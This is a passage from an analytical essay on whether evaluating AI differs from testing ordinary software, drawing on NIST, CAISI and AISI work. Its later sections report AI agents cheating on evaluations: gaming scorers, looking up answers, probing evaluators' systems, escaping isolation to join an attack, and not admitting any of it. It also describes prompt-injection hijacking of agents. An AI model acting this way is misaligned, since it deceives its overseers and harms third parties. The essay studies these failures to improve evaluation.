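The two positions are compatible, since most controls can carry over while a few threats are new. Both are also mainly about protecting AI systems, and evaluators may need a new way to test an old safeguard. For example, a limit on refunds is an ordinary control, but evaluators have to talk to the chatbot to find out whether it can be persuaded to split one large refund into ten small ones. However, Pillitteri's slides suggest that organisations can use NIST's existing procedures for assessing controls, which brings her close to CISA on testing as well.

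Her approach had a practical motive similar to CISA's. Security practitioners had told NIST that they were already fully occupied with current operations, and had asked it to build on existing frameworks and not, in CISA's phrase, to "reinvent the wheel".

### Measuring what people can do with AI

On 24 November 2026 the same NIST centre, by then renamed, asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to a method that has little in common with ordinary software testing. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and "uplift" is the amount by which AI improves what people can do. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

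*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually measure it. They run a randomised controlled trial, like those used to test drugs, and compare people who have the AI with people who have whatever they would otherwise use. The utility could randomly assign 400 customers with billing disputes to either the chatbot or the existing website and telephone line, then compare how many in each group settle their dispute within a week. A researcher worried about weapons could give beginners a harmless laboratory task and see whether those with a model do better than those with only a search engine.

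The 500-question test can't provide this information. A chatbot might answer 90 per cent of questions correctly and still help nobody, because customers already find the same answers on the website. A less accurate one might help a great deal if the telephone line is always busy. The Frontier Model Forum similarly asks people evaluating a model's dangers to consider "marginal risk", the risk that the model adds to what people could already do with other tools.

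Such trials are difficult to run well. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage. They also found emerging solutions, including shared task libraries and evaluation tools that track versions, as programmers have done for decades. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, take their framework for judging such trials from a 2002 work on experimental design. They draw on economics, medicine and psychology, and on software engineering, which has its own tradition of controlled experiments.

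Software companies also run randomised comparisons. For more than twenty years, web companies have shown different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and counted how many click or buy. An uplift study fits NIST's definition of evaluation, as long as the researchers document their method, so CISA can reasonably count it as TEVV.

A trial with 400 customers is harder to reconcile with CISA's claim that testing AI differs from testing other software only at the tactical level. The security firm that tests the utility's billing site every year couldn't add such a trial to its usual visit. Somebody would have to recruit the participants, decide what the comparison group may use, protect people from harm and wait for the results, by which time the supplier might have replaced the model. These tasks affect how an organisation plans and organises its testing, and Spring and Bawa say that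 AI and other software are alike in that respect.

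## Where the two views part: test results, repairs and behaviour under test

A tester who finds no faults wants to know how safe the system is, and one who finds a fault wants to know whether the repair worked. Both usually assume that the system won't interfere with the test. Software engineers have decades of experience with these three issues, and evidence about AI has built up since the CISA post, so Spring and Bawa's claim can be checked against both.

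### What a clean test run establishes

Suppose the utility's chatbot has a 1 per cent chance of giving a dangerous answer to any question about leaks. If staff ask it 100 independent questions about leaks, there is about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) that every answer will be safe and they will miss the problem.

A chatbot that fails 1 per cent of the time would answer 299 questions without a failure just under 5 per cent of the time. So if all 299 answers are clean, the utility can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To allow for one failure in the test, it has to plan for 473 questions.

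That may satisfy a small utility. But if the supplier's model answers a million such questions a day across all its clients, a 1 per cent failure rate means 10,000 dangerous answers a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean answers in a row, and somebody would have to judge each one.

The formula also assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows what can happen when the chances differ. The centre's staff attacked an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet by hiding instructions in the data it read, as in the refund email described earlier. They used five malicious tasks, such as sending a login code to a stranger. Single attempts succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, and the figure rose to 80 per cent when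 the staff tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had had a 57 per cent chance on every try, all of them would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. Some attacks must have had a far lower chance than others, so the average is a poor estimate of any single attack's chance of success.

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied the same formula to life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a program has a chance p of failing on each input, its chance of failing at least once in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

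Butler and Finelli also explain why a program that always gives the same output for the same input can still seem to fail at random. The outside world supplies the program's inputs in an order that nobody controls. This explanation supports Spring and Bawa's phrase "fundamentally probabilistic" better than Rice's theorem does.

All these figures describe ordinary use. An attacker looks for an input that makes the system fail, then keeps using it. Suppose the chatbot leaks account data only in response to one odd version of the landlord story, which no honest customer would write. The utility could collect three million clean answers and correctly conclude that customers almost never cause a leak, but someone who knew the story could get the data whenever they liked. Similarly, random network traffic would hardly ever have contained the bytes that gave attackers control of NGINX. Security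 testers have always had to search for flaws as well as take samples.

Searching for attacks works well against AI. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though much more often against some than others.

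A second layer of protection helps less if it tends to miss the same malicious requests as the first. If a chatbot and a separate filter each miss 1 per cent of malicious requests, only one in 10,000 should get past both, provided that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli warned against assuming independence. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI models seem to share weaknesses too, since some attacks from the contest often worked on other models and in other situations.

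On this question the evidence favours CISA, because software engineers have long understood the limits of a clean test run. But they also had another source of confidence, mathematical proof. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems need such proof, and that it is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. Nobody designs large language models that way, and because of the specification problem, nobody could write down most of what would need to be proved. AI evaluators therefore have to rely more on testing, even though testing works no better for AI than for other software. Companies could help show how much this matters by publishing the failure rates they estimated before release alongside the rates they later observed in use.

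### Whether a repair works

If the billing site charges a late fee one day early, a programmer finds and fixes the faulty comparison, then repeats the test that exposed it. The programmer can also read the corrected line and see why it is right for every date, including those nobody tested.

The flaw exposed by the landlord story is harder to repair. The supplier could retrain the model to refuse such requests. The model might then also refuse similar stories that nobody has tried yet, but its answers on unrelated subjects might change. The utility could instead add a filter that blocks messages like the landlord's. This leaves the model unchanged, so staff can easily see what is different, but the filter may block real landlords and miss someone who claims to be a letting agent.

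The best repair is still the separate PIN program, which engineers can check like any other code, but it does nothing to prevent bad advice about a burst pipe.

CAISI's hijacking experiments show how misleading a successful retest can be. The centre tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks worked only 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that they weren't designed for. The utility would run the same risk if it added twenty versions of the landlord story to its question set and relied on those alone.

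Software patches can be too narrow as well. Google's Project Zero, which studies security flaws, counted 18 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Still, a programmer who looks for the underlying cause can often find it in the code and remove it.

Retraining also limits how far earlier test results apply. Butler and Finelli treat a repaired program as a new program, so strictly speaking the utility's 299 clean answers count only for the version that gave them. After changing code, programmers can often rerun only the tests that the change affects, but the utility would have to repeat all its tests after retraining.

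#### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, has argued that the work of repairing guardrails can never be finished. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, sets out to prove that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

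Vassilev begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some prompts. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only true statements whose proofs it can verify. The argument then has five steps.

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text, such as a question about the weather and an instruction to ignore it.
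2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Now write a search program that goes through longer and longer forbidden prompts and proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt. The search program then outputs that prompt and stops.
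4. This search program is short. Only the number n in it varies, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits, which is 20 bits for a million. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output a prompt that no such program can output. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

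Vassilev makes a similar argument for real systems, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The limit is so large that nobody could test every possible prompt.

The argument for the ideal system finds truths about forbidden prompts that the checker can't verify, but these truths concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. A guardrail only has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden. Vassilev infers in a single sentence, without a derivation, that the limit on verifying program length also applies to this task. The search program in the third step also has to identify forbidden prompts, which guardrails supposedly can't do perfectly. A chatbot that refuses every prompt is a simple counterexample to the conclusion as worded, because no prompt can get past its guardrail. Such a chatbot is useless, so a complete proof would need some condition that the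 system remain useful.

A complete proof would not settle the dispute with CISA either. Vassilev applies the result to every kind of AI system because they all work by computation, but an ordinary spam filter does too, so this reasoning doesn't distinguish AI from other software.

#### Updating AI and patching software

When NIST announced the proof in June 2026, it urged organisations to abandon a "one and done" approach to AI security and to monitor and update their systems continuously. Vassilev recommends that red teams keep looking for new attacks, developers keep strengthening guardrails against them, and organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers.

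This is good advice with or without the theorem, and it closely resembles ordinary software security, where people responsible for large computer networks don't think one round of testing is enough. Microsoft has released security patches monthly since 2003, and CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are exploiting so that organisations know what to patch first.

Vassilev's stronger argument for a difference is about language and doesn't depend on the proof. Unknown flaws in conventional software have been hard to find and exploit, often requiring a government's resources. A language model accepts ordinary sentences, and people can hide a harmful request in metaphor, role play, a rare dialect or extreme politeness. Each update blocks some of these disguises, but there are always others to try.

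For now, the evidence on repairs supports CISA's critics, at least for flaws inside the model. AI and conventional software both need constant updates, but a programmer can often explain why a patch removes a fault, while an AI developer usually has to infer from more tests that a repair worked. Evaluators could measure this difference by giving new red teams the same amount of time to get around repaired guardrails and recent software patches, then comparing how many of each held. Better methods for tracing how a model produces its answers could narrow the gap if they let developers check a repair without trying thousands of prompts.

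### Whether the system stays passive

People who test AI agents have reason to worry that an agent will look up the answers, a concern that doesn't arise with the utility's billing site. Suppose the utility tests an agent that handles billing disputes and scores it by counting the disputes marked as settled. The agent could get full marks by marking every dispute as settled without helping anyone.

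In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported behaviour of this kind in CAISI's tests of coding and hacking ability, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how evaluators have set it up, so a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or intending to deceive. They used an AI tool to search old test records and found that some models had looked up solutions online and others had satisfied the scoring program without doing the task.

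Successful cheating was rare on most of the tests. Hamin and Edelman found it in 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the records for two well-known benchmarks, but in 4.8 per cent for a third. These are minimum figures because the tool may have missed cases. CAISI reported that unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

Later evidence is more worrying. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked for cheating in its hacking tests had tried to cheat at least some of the time. In one test, which was impossible to solve because staff had set it up wrongly, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. That same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate during a hacking test, and about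 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported these findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry for the evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

Ordinary software has also behaved differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, points out that the tests made this possible, because regulators followed a standard procedure and measured only exhaust emissions, so a manufacturer could work out in advance what a test would look like.

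Engineers wrote the Volkswagen software to detect tests, and researchers later found the code that did so. An AI model can cheat without anyone at the company writing an instruction to do so. NIST's *Background*, published with the CAISI findings, suggests that models may learn to exploit loopholes during training, when developers reward them for high scores and some unintended solutions score well. An honest supplier could therefore unknowingly deliver a model that cheats, and an inspector would have no line of code to look for.

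Even as a precedent, the Volkswagen case only partly helps CISA. According to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, the researchers wanted a "new breed of techniques" for checking software that may hide its behaviour. One of them, Kirill Levchenko, said that testing cars on rollers in a laboratory was "just not enough anymore".

CISA's position looks stronger on remedies. Most of the advice in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* is careful test engineering: restricting internet access, removing files that give away the answer, stopping the agent from changing the scoring files, and adding checks it can't see. CAISI also found fault with its own instructions. On one benchmark, it had never told the models not to look up solutions. On another, it had banned them from looking up any further information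 about a flaw, although it thought downloading the program's source code was reasonable. Security analysts have also long run viruses on isolated machines, and the same precautions can help contain an agent.

Evaluators also have to find out how an agent got its score, which means reading long records of what it did. CAISI uses other AI models to flag suspicious passages and has people check them. Asking the agent can't replace this review, because in AISI's experiments models did not consistently acknowledge that they had tried to cheat, and they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews the records behind its published results by hand and knows of no undetected cheating in them, but it expects detection to become harder as models improve.

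The behaviour therefore supports CISA's critics, because a tester of ordinary software seldom has to suspect the product when its maker is honest. It is less clear whether established methods can handle it. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, but NIST cites research from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more when given impossible tasks. Evaluators could learn more by closing the known loopholes in a set of tests and then giving those tests to each new generation of models. Ordinary test engineering would be enough if successful cheating stayed rare, but if new models found loopholes faster than evaluators could close them, the utility could learn less and less from a high score about what its agent could do.
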